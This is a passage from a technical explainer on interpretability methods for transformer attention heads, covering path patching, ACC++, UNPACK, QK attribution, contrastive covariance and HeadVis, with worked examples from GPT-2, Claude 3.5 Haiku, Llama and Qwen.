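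They tested this without the autoencoders by replacing both induction layers' output at the second "John" with their output from a different prompt. That prompt used other names and had extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the two layers' output to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%.

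The signal therefore depends mainly on "and", but also somewhat on other cues. The earlier experiments couldn't have shown this because in sentences like "When Mary and John went", the first name always comes before "and", so the two explanations predict the same results.

### Singular directions of the QK matrix

Path patching requires many runs and a suitable source prompt. Tracing a head's inputs from a single run would be simpler, but almost every earlier head writes at least a little into the directions that a later head reads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) presents a way to separate the important contributions from the rest.

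They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is the paired direction on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. A pair adds a large positive amount to the score when the query token has a large component along $u_k$ and the key token has a large component of the same sign along $v_k$.

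A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. On IOI prompts, a large attention score usually came from 20 or fewer of them, and often from two or three. To separate these pairs from noise, Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of pairs whose contributions to the score add up to zero or less. If the contributions are 5, 3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.6, the last four add up to −0.1, so only 5 and 3 remain. They then counted an earlier head as important only if it wrote in the directions of the remaining pairs.

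This rule is a heuristic, and a singular direction may not correspond to a single concept. The relevant pairs also vary with the input, so researchers can't choose one set from the weights and reuse it for every prompt.

### ACC++ step by step

The same group developed this idea into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version, ACC++, which searches for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop a head from attending to a given token.

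ACC++ takes an attention event, which consists of one head, one query token $i$ and one key token $j$, where the head's attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is above a threshold $\tau = k/n$. Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. For IOI the researchers used $k = 2.5$, so the threshold at the end of a 16-token prompt is about 0.16.

For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the query token is the sum of 118 vectors: the embedding and the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine earlier MLPs.

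ACC++ splits each component's output along the head's 64 query-side singular directions. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, so 118 components give 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates. Each candidate contributes to the score of every key token, and a token's score is exactly the sum of these contributions.

**Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight.** Since tokens compete in the softmax, ACC++ considers a candidate's effect on all of them. It uses integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, which scales all the scores up from zero and adds up each candidate's effect along the way:

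$$\text{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_{cj} - \sum_{l \le i} p_l(t)\, C_{cl}\Big)\,dt$$

$C_{cl}$ is the amount that candidate $c$ adds to the score of token $l$, and $p(t)$ is the set of attention weights when all scores are multiplied by $t$. A candidate that adds 2 to every token's score gets a value of zero, because it changes no weights. A candidate that lowers only the score of "John" gets a positive value for attention to "Mary", so a signal that inhibits one token can count as a cause of attention to another. For each token, the values for all candidates add up to its attention weight minus $1/n$, the weight it would have if attention were spread evenly over all $n$ tokens.

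ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidate, recomputes the attention weight, and repeats until the weight is below $\tau$. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention. Because the ranking stays fixed, a smaller set might also bring the weight below $\tau$.

The same procedure applies to the key-side directions. Here, removing a candidate takes it out of every key token at once, so the competing tokens change too.

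ACC++ works recursively, starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. Whenever it finds that an earlier head sent a signal, it traces what made that head attend where it did, and it continues until no attention is left to explain.

ACC also used singular directions, but it selected components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. The changes make the circuits much smaller, as these averages for IOI prompts show:

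| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The smaller graph shows that most of what ACC included wasn't needed to push the attention weight below the threshold, though it isn't necessarily more accurate. The circuits ACC++ found matched those from earlier studies about as well as ACC's did, and most of the ACC++ signals used only one singular direction.

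Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal, based on the 40 passages where the signal was strongest. A language model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

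The test is lenient because the judge saw passages that the description was based on. Median accuracy in the three models was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features from sparse autoencoders score 0.76 on a similar test. The decline from GPT-2 to Gemma suggests that signals may be harder to describe in larger models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

One trace shows how an MLP can shape a query. Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to ACC++, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 query for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the last token. The trace doesn't show why the MLP wrote this signal, because ACC++ doesn't trace causes back through MLPs.

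### Circuits that differ between prompts

Because ACC++ needs only one run, it can produce a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco and colleagues compared these circuits by how many connections and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the groups were smaller and more numerous, and depended mainly on the wording of the sentence. A single circuit for the whole task would hide these differences.

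In GPT-2, the two groups use many of the same heads, but those heads receive different signals. The signals sent to name mover 9.9 in the two groups have a negative cosine similarity, so their directions are more than 90 degrees apart. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

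This fits the finding about "and", but it partly contradicts Wang and colleagues' assumption that the name movers' keys matter little. Their method would have had trouble detecting the signal at "Kelly" because their source prompts changed the names but kept the sentence structure. The second name was still the second item in a pair, so patching from those prompts would have replaced the signal with an almost identical one.

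The researchers then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the languages shared heads and some signals, while other signals were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike. The correlation between circuit distance and linguistic distance was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

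### UNPACK

UNPACK also works from a single run, but it divides up credit for the answer instead of removing signals. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) treat attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, in which scores select from a set of values. UNPACK fixes these selections (the attention weights and MLP activations) at their levels in the run, so it can pass credit backwards from the answer using simple proportions.

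Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and 90% of that comes from attending to "Mary". That token receives a credit of 2.7. UNPACK divides this equally among the query, the key and the value, so each gets 0.9. If an S-inhibition head supplies 40% of the score on the query side, it receives 0.36. The procedure continues until all credit reaches the input tokens. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, a lower limit on the denominator stops the shares from becoming very large.

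Chen and colleagues tested whether this recovers the connections in the IOI circuit. Over 100 prompts, they traced back from the name movers and ranked the earlier heads, leaving out the first layer. S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace of the query branch, with a median rank of 1, and in 48% of traces of the key branch, with a median rank of 10. UNPACK also recovered the links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values, and from previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys. It therefore identifies both which heads are involved and how each affects the next.

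First-layer components were a problem because they received high credit on every prompt. When the researchers switched to sentences without a repeated name, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the relevant branches. First-layer components appeared almost as often as before, so they seem to provide a constant background. UNPACK's method of dividing credit may contribute to their high credit. It measures a component's share of the score itself, so a component that raises every token's score equally can receive credit for the query, while ACC++ would give it none.

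### What the methods assume

| Method | What it requires | Main assumption | What a connection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Many runs and a source prompt | The source prompt removes the relevant information and little else | Changing this path changes the answer |
| ACC++ | One run | Heads communicate along singular directions, and the threshold separates important attention from the rest | Removing this signal helps push one attention weight below the threshold |
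| UNPACK | One run | Selections stay fixed, and the query, key and value deserve equal credit | This component supplied part of a score or value |

Only path patching directly measures the effect on the answer, and self-repair can still hide part of that effect. ACC++ tests a narrower claim because it recalculates one head's attention and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its connections explain why a head attended to a token, but not which component supplied the information the head passed on. UNPACK also follows values, but it measures contributions to the original run, and removing a large contributor might not change the answer. Chen and colleagues describe UNPACK as a complement to interventions.

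A signal can direct a head's attention without helping the model reach the right answer. The negative name movers attend to "Mary", as the ordinary name movers do, but lower its logit, so a signal that directs their attention there works against the right answer. A signal can also steer a head whose value vectors are too small to affect the answer much. Conversely, duplicate-token heads affect the answer by changing the S-inhibition heads' values, even where the S-inhibition heads' attention stays the same.

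A traced signal therefore needs a second test, in which the researcher removes it during a full run and measures the logit difference. Franco and colleagues did this for some of their IOI signals. Removing them changed the model's performance more than removing random signals did, although the residual vectors kept almost the same length and direction.

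## Breaking an attention score into features

The signals that Franco and colleagues trace between heads are directions in a head's query and key spaces, and researchers must then work out what each direction represents. Two other methods start from known meanings. QK attribution breaks an attention score into pairs of features that already have labels, and contrastive covariance finds where a head's queries and keys encode a property the researcher has specified.

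### QK attribution

An attention score splits exactly into contributions from pairs of components, and Kamath and colleagues do the same with pairs of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which rewrites the vector at token $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im} f_m + b + e_i$$

Here $z_{im}$ is the strength of feature $m$ at token $i$, $f_m$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a bias that is the same for every token, and $e_i$ is the error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both tokens gives

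$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(\sum_m z_{im} f_m + b + e_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_n z_{jn} f_n + b + e_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out produces one term for every pairing of a query-side part with a key-side part. Feature $m$ on the query side and feature $n$ on the key side contribute

$$z_{im}\, z_{jn}\, \frac{f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The remaining terms involve the bias or the error on at least one side. If 100 features are active at each token, each side has 102 parts, including the bias and the error, so there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, which sum to the score. The researcher sorts them by size and reads the labels of the largest. Normalisation and rotary encoding affect these terms as they do in the breakdown by component.

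The fraction in that last formula depends only on the weights, so researchers can study it without running the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the query and key vectors that each feature would produce in the heads of the next layer. They point out that a feature can help direct attention even if it doesn't correspond to any recognisable token. However, their calculation normalises each feature separately, while a real model normalises the whole residual vector. The features' strengths also matter, because two features can interact strongly in the weights but never be active in the same text.

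### A two-feature example

Take the score between the last "Aunt" and "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, and suppose that each token has two active features. All the numbers here are invented. Each cell multiplies the two strengths by the interaction weight:

| | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", strength 3 | "First name" at "Sally", strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt or uncle" at "Aunt", strength 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
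| "A name comes next" at "Aunt", strength 1 | 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The contributions of the four feature pairs add up to 5.6. If the bias terms contribute 0.9 and the error terms −0.5, the score is 6.0. The largest of the four contributions comes from pairing "aunt or uncle" with "name of an aunt or uncle", and the second largest from pairing "a name comes next" with "first name".

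Now suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom. "Tom" has the same "first name" feature and the same bias and error terms, but it isn't the name of an aunt or uncle, so its score is 2.4. The gap of 3.6 comes entirely from the first column and gives "Sally" about 37 times the weight of "Tom". The term of 1.6 ranks second in the list for "Sally", but "Tom" has it too, so it doesn't contribute to the gap. It might still explain why the head attends more to "Sally" than to "visiting".

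### What frozen attention leaves out

A list of feature pairs is useful only for a head that affects the answer. To find such heads, Kamath and colleagues connect QK attribution to attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt, with nodes that are features at individual tokens and edges that measure how much one feature contributed to another.

Earlier versions of these graphs froze the attention weights. The original trace of the "Aunt Sally" prompt did this, so it does not show the role of the features at the last "Aunt" in drawing attention to "Sally". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also froze the weights and acknowledged that this hides the part features play in QK composition.

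These graphs also added up the effects of all heads, so they didn't show whose attention needed explaining. Head loadings supply this information. For an edge from feature $n$ at token $j$ to feature $m$ at token $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = z_{jn}\, z'_{im}\left(f_m'^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h f_n\right) A^h_{ij}$$

where the primes mark the next layer's features. Suppose the two strengths are 3 and 2, and the OV circuit's contribution in the brackets is 0.5. A head with an attention weight of 0.8 then has a loading of 2.4, and a head with the same OV circuit but a weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.15. The researcher would run QK attribution on the first of these heads.

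The formula works only for features in adjacent layers. Across several layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a path across five layers can use one head or none at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or about 370,000, combinations, not counting the different tokens it could pass through. Placing features at every layer avoids this problem, but edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so a graph may describe only the prompt it came from.

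### Aunt Sally

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small set of heads carried "Sally" from the first sentence to the last "Aunt". QK attribution suggested that these heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings and changed the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' keys. The heads' values and the rest of the model still received the original features. When the researchers removed the features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The features therefore affected the answer by determining where the heads attended.

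The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. This would be a form of self-repair through attention, and it means a correct explanation of one head's score may still explain little of the model's answer.

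The model also had to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. An earlier group of heads attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and copied that information to "Sally". In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head does this using position. In Haiku, however, the main interaction was between "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which also respond to words such as "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues did not measure the effect of position, although they expect it to matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

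One head can make several comparisons at once. In an example with a longer name, "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query interacted with features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak.

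The head therefore can't simply add up all the evidence on each side and multiply the totals, because a product $(a+b)(c+d)$ contains $ad$ and $bc$ as well as $ac$ and $bd$. To get only $ac + bd$, the head needs at least two independent pairs of directions. The query-side bias also interacted with general name features, so these heads seem to favour names regardless of the current token.

### The "correct answer" feature

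Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The frozen graph traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list but didn't show why the model chose that letter.

The heads with high loadings responded to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath, et al., 2026) describes the matching query feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". The query-side bias also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to pick an option.

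Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys of option B, and in some runs also added it to option A or C. The changes to the model's answer supported their explanation. For each option, they intervened on all tokens from its text to the start of the next option's text, so the experiment doesn't show which of these tokens matters most.

These heads resemble the head in Chinchilla that seems to move information from the correct option's text to the last token. They have a different function from the "correct letter" heads, which find the label after the model has selected an option.

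The trace only partly explained how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The "correct answer" feature appeared to come from features for the end of World War II, both in the question and at "1945". But the autoencoder's error terms obscured what information the model had moved between these tokens, so the trace could not fully show how the model used its knowledge of history.

Luger and colleagues also looked for other features that this head treats like "correct answer" by multiplying each feature's direction by $W_K$ and comparing the results. The closest matches were other features that mark content as relevant, though they were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Because the head maps these features to similar keys, different prompts can produce different lists of feature pairs even when the head is making much the same comparison.

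### Concordance and discordance heads

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling "yellow" and comparing it with the stated colour.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, while tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received most of their input from "banana". The heads explained why the results differed, while the features at "banana", many of them general noun features, did not. In the yellow prompt, one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the information, and in the red prompt another group, the discordance heads, carried it.

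Both groups can attend from the colour back to "banana", with opposite preferences:

| Interaction between query and key | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" and "banana" | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "Red" and "banana" | Lowers it | Raises it |

A concordance head that attends to "banana" converts that input into a "plausible property" feature, while a discordance head converts similar input into a "discordant statement" feature. The comparison happens in the attention score. A graph that sums over all heads and holds their attention fixed shows neither step.

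In the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

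The same heads responded to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the query at "23" carried a feature for numbers spaced 5 apart. Its interaction with "5" raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score. Replacing "5" with "6" reversed both effects. The model seems to have checked one property that the right answer should have. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that it first calculated the sum.

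The weights also support the idea that the heads detect agreement and conflict, and this evidence doesn't depend on the autoencoder's features. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly, when a query and a key have the same content along some direction, a positive eigenvalue raises the score and a negative one lowers it. It remains unclear how many kinds of property the heads can check.

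### When many heads share one edge

QK attribution is manageable when a few heads carry an edge, but sometimes dozens do. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of heads by changing the model. They gave each attention connection in GPT-2 a gate that can close completely, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss below a set limit. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, yet the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50.

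For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect along the edges from features for "large" to the prediction "small". Reaching 80% in the original model took more than forty of its 144 heads. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to explain 90% of an edge.

Draye and colleagues say their result agrees with a similar case in Haiku, but the details differ. Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". Its heads matched "opposite" features in the query with adjective features in the key, and weakening the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" and its French synonyms. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features influenced the keys, and the queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. The two models may do the task differently. The extra training may also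 have changed how GPT-2 does it, so a circuit in the sparse model may differ from the original's.

### Contrastive covariance

Lee and colleagues need no autoencoder. For a given query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches it on a chosen property and another, $k^-$, that doesn't. The two keys agree on everything else. The researchers average the products of queries and keys over many such sets and subtract:

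$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

The matrix $qk^\top$ contains the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key. The attention score uses only the sum of its diagonal, which is the dot product. The full matrix also shows which directions in the query are paired with which directions in the key.

The subtraction isolates the chosen property. Suppose the residual vectors encode two labels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, so that

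$$q = W_Q(B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2) \qquad k = W_K(A_1 z_1' + A_2 z_2')$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ place the labels in the residual stream, and a prime marks the key token's labels. If the labels are independent and average zero, products of $z_1$ with $z_2$ vanish on average. The product of $z_2$ with $z_2'$ is the same for both kinds of key, so it cancels. This leaves

$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1\Big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 (z_1^-)^\top]\Big) A_1^\top W_K^\top$$

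where $z_1^-$ is a label that doesn't match. Only the first label remains.

For example, suppose a head has two dimensions. Let $c$ be 1 for fruit and −1 for vehicles, and let $p$ be 1 for large things and −1 for small ones. The query is $(3c, p)$ and the key is $(c', 2p')$. Suppose also that sizes match somewhat more often than not, so that $pp'$ averages 0.5. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

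The first matrix comes from keys in the right category and the second from keys in the wrong category. Size disappears, and the remainder shows that the head compares categories along its first dimension.

In a real head, the directions rarely line up with single entries, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$. One set of singular vectors gives the directions that encode the property in the queries, and the other set gives the directions that encode it in the keys. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm gives how many dimensions the property occupies.

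### The toy task and superposition

Lee and colleagues tested the method on their artificial matching task, where they knew the right answer. The heads had queries and keys with 8 or 16 entries, and each of the two hidden labels had between 2 and 12 dimensions. The method found the correct number of dimensions for both labels as long as their combined total did not exceed the number of entries in the head's queries and keys.

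The researchers then swapped two tokens' coordinates in the parts of the key space that the method had identified. Swapping the coordinates for both labels moved all the attention from the correct token to the other one. Swapping coordinates along random directions had a much smaller effect, except when the labels took up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random swap then exchanges almost the entire key.

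The method failed when the labels had more dimensions than the head. The head then put them in superposition, storing both labels in overlapping directions, and the recovered numbers no longer matched the true ones. Suppose a head has only one dimension for two labels, $a$ and $b$, and uses $2a + b$ as its query and $2a' + b'$ as its key. Their product is

$$4aa' + 2ab' + 2ba' + bb'$$

The query's first label now interacts with the key's second label, and no direction represents only one label. Any change to $a$ in the key also changes $b$.

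Superposition didn't stop the heads from doing the task. Accuracy dropped noticeably, to about 85%, only when the labels were continuous and the head had 8 dimensions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes some overlap harmless, because the right token only has to score higher than the other tokens. They don't know how often this happens in language models, which have to match many more than two properties.

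Even with enough room, the model may divide what a researcher considers one feature into smaller parts. When a label consisted of several independent numbers, the heads often matched each number separately. The method still found the right overall space for the label, but a researcher who treated the label as one feature would have missed this division.

### Categories and bindings in Llama and Qwen

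Lee and colleagues first studied filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B, using 2,000 prompts that listed items from several categories and asked for one of them. They picked the three heads that most favoured the requested items. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each occupied a single dimension, and the queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members.

The single dimension may partly reflect the method. If all queries for fruit are nearly the same vector, $\Delta C$ for fruit is close to the outer product of that vector and an average difference between keys. Such a matrix has only one dimension, however complicated the keys are.

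The intervention is better evidence. On 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped the category coordinates of an item that fitted the request with those of one that didn't. This shifted attention to the wrong item far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the right item, so these heads must also use properties that the five categories don't cover.

Next, they looked at binding, using prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a given object. Nine heads attended to the right box often enough to study. They found the positional signal by comparing the box whose place in the list matched the queried object with the other boxes, and the lexical signal by replacing the queried object's name with another and comparing the results. The positional signal usually took up two or three dimensions, and the lexical signal nine or ten.

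Changing either signal in the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Random changes had almost no effect. A head can therefore simultaneously use two of the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described, in largely separate parts of its query-key space. Lee and colleagues repeated the filter-head and binding interventions in Qwen 3-4B.

They could then divide an attention score between the two signals. They split each query into a positional part, a lexical part and a remainder, and took the dot product of each with the key:

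$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_{\text{pos}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_{\text{lex}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In one example, the lexical part contributed more than the positional part, though it also had more dimensions. The breakdown showed that both signals partly favoured wrong boxes, which a researcher could easily have missed by looking only at the attention weights. Part of the score remained unexplained. Where the two signals overlap, each one's share of the score depends on which the researcher removes first.

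### Choosing between the methods

QK attribution can reveal interactions that researchers weren't looking for. For the banana prompt, researchers expected the model to recall the right colour, and a contrastive test of that idea might have missed the discordance heads. Contrastive covariance finds only the properties that researchers name and can vary in a controlled way. If something else changes along with the property, the method picks that up too. For instance, if the fruits in a set of prompts usually come early in the list, the "fruit" direction may partly represent position.

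However, QK attribution needs a large dictionary of accurately labeled features for every layer, whereas contrastive covariance needs only queries, keys and suitable prompts. If the dictionary has no feature for the relevant property, that property's contribution ends up in the error terms or spread over several loosely related features. QK attribution is also harder to apply outside the laboratories that train such dictionaries, although Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now lists the strongest feature pairs for an open model, Qwen3-1.7B, using learned replacement units for its heads.

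The Haiku experiments follow a few prompts all the way to the model's answer, while Lee and colleagues' interventions cover a thousand prompts at a time but measure only how attention shifts. The interventions therefore don't show whether the answer would change.

The singular vectors of $W_Q^\top W_K$ can be computed without a dictionary or a property named in advance. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a language model to describe the top three vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, and finds that one head can have several interpretations. As with the signals in ACC++, the labels are assigned after the vectors are found and may not describe them accurately.

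### Why the other tokens lost

A breakdown of one score cannot show whether a token received the most attention because it matched well or because nothing else matched better. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. When A appears, B's attention weight falls, although every term in the breakdown of B's score stays the same. Luger and colleagues, who studied one pair of tokens at a time, concede that such logic "would be invisible to us".

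Subtracting one breakdown from the other solves this for a single rival, as in the comparison of "Sally" with "Tom", because the features that both tokens share cancel out. But a long text may contain thousands of rivals, and neither method automatically selects the important ones.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, search the weights of GPT-2 small for key features likely to compete for a head's attention. They start with a feature in the head's output and find the key feature that most promotes it, then the query feature that attends most strongly to that key. They then look for a distractor, another key feature that attracts the same query even more but suppresses the output feature.

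One output feature in the first layer responds to web addresses, where "://" comes before "com". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://", which weakens the feature. The rule is therefore closer to "a web address that doesn't contain 'twitter'", which would be hard to guess from examples where the feature is active.

Between 5% and 25% of the texts that fitted a rule also contained its distractor. When the researchers inserted a distractor word one to four times, the output feature weakened further with each copy, so the competition is real. They tested this only in the first layer, where a feature corresponds closely to a word. It is less clear how many features have distractors, since the paper's figures range from over a quarter to a majority. The search considers only one leading pair of features per output, and it finds possible distractors in general without identifying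 which ones mattered in a particular text.

ACC++ accounts for every competing token in a text, but it ranks unlabelled directions. Researchers could rank pairs of labelled features in the same way.

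## Checking the explanation on ordinary text

Name movers, filter heads and retrieval heads take their names from the tasks researchers used to find them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* criticises this practice for producing a long list of labels without showing how the heads are related. The labels also leave out whatever else the heads do. Very little ordinary text resembles "John gave a drink to", so a head found on such sentences is probably doing something else, or nothing, most of the time.

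Most heads seem to have several unrelated roles, at least in small models. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten autoencoder features that the head contributed to most. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, although the estimate depends on their judgement of which features belong together.

### From strong examples to a tested rule

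To find out what a head does in general, a researcher can run the model on a broad sample of text and work in three steps:

1. Collect the places where the head attends most strongly, along with some weaker ones.
2. Form a rule that predicts, for any two tokens, whether the head attends from one to the other.
3. Test the rule on new text in both directions. The head should attend strongly only where the rule applies (specificity), and it should attend wherever the rule applies (sensitivity).

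Kissane and colleagues ran both tests on a single feature in a two-layer model. The feature seemed to mean "'board' comes next", as at the final "black" in "blackboard: shared black". They wrote a program that flags every repeated token whose earlier occurrence preceded "board". The program flagged nearly every token where the feature was strongly active, but missed some where it was weakly active. In a million tokens, it also flagged 68 where the feature was inactive. The researchers read all 68 and concluded that "board" wasn't a sensible prediction there, often because another word was more likely. That explanation is reasonable, but it changes the rule, and the new rule would need to be tested on a new sample.

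A whole head is harder to check than one feature. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for browsing a head's attention over a large dataset. It combines examples of strong attention, summary scores for each head, and QK attribution. They used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* announces a public version that covers over 36,000 heads in 37 models.

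### An induction head that matches rhymes

HeadVis finds candidate induction heads with the induction score, which is a head's average attention weight on the pairs of tokens where literal induction would occur:

$$\text{induction score}(h) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} A^h_{ij}$$

$P$ contains every pair in which token $j$ comes right after an earlier occurrence of token $i$. Luger and colleagues computed the score on ordinary text, whereas Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens.

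Early-layer heads with high induction scores often copied literally. One head in a middle layer also did ordinary induction, but its strongest attention in one poem went from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier in the poem, so the induction score doesn't count this attention. According to QK attribution, a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

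The head's OV circuit worked exactly as in literal induction, reading a line break and making another line break more likely. Only the matching was looser. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, items at the same place in two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Screening by induction score alone can miss all of these heads.

### A line-width head with three jobs

The second head, in an early layer, was already known from earlier work on how the model keeps track of the width of a line. It attends from one line break to a previous one, which helps the model count the characters in between. On broad text, Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things as well:

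| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | Two successive lines | From a line break to a previous one |
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

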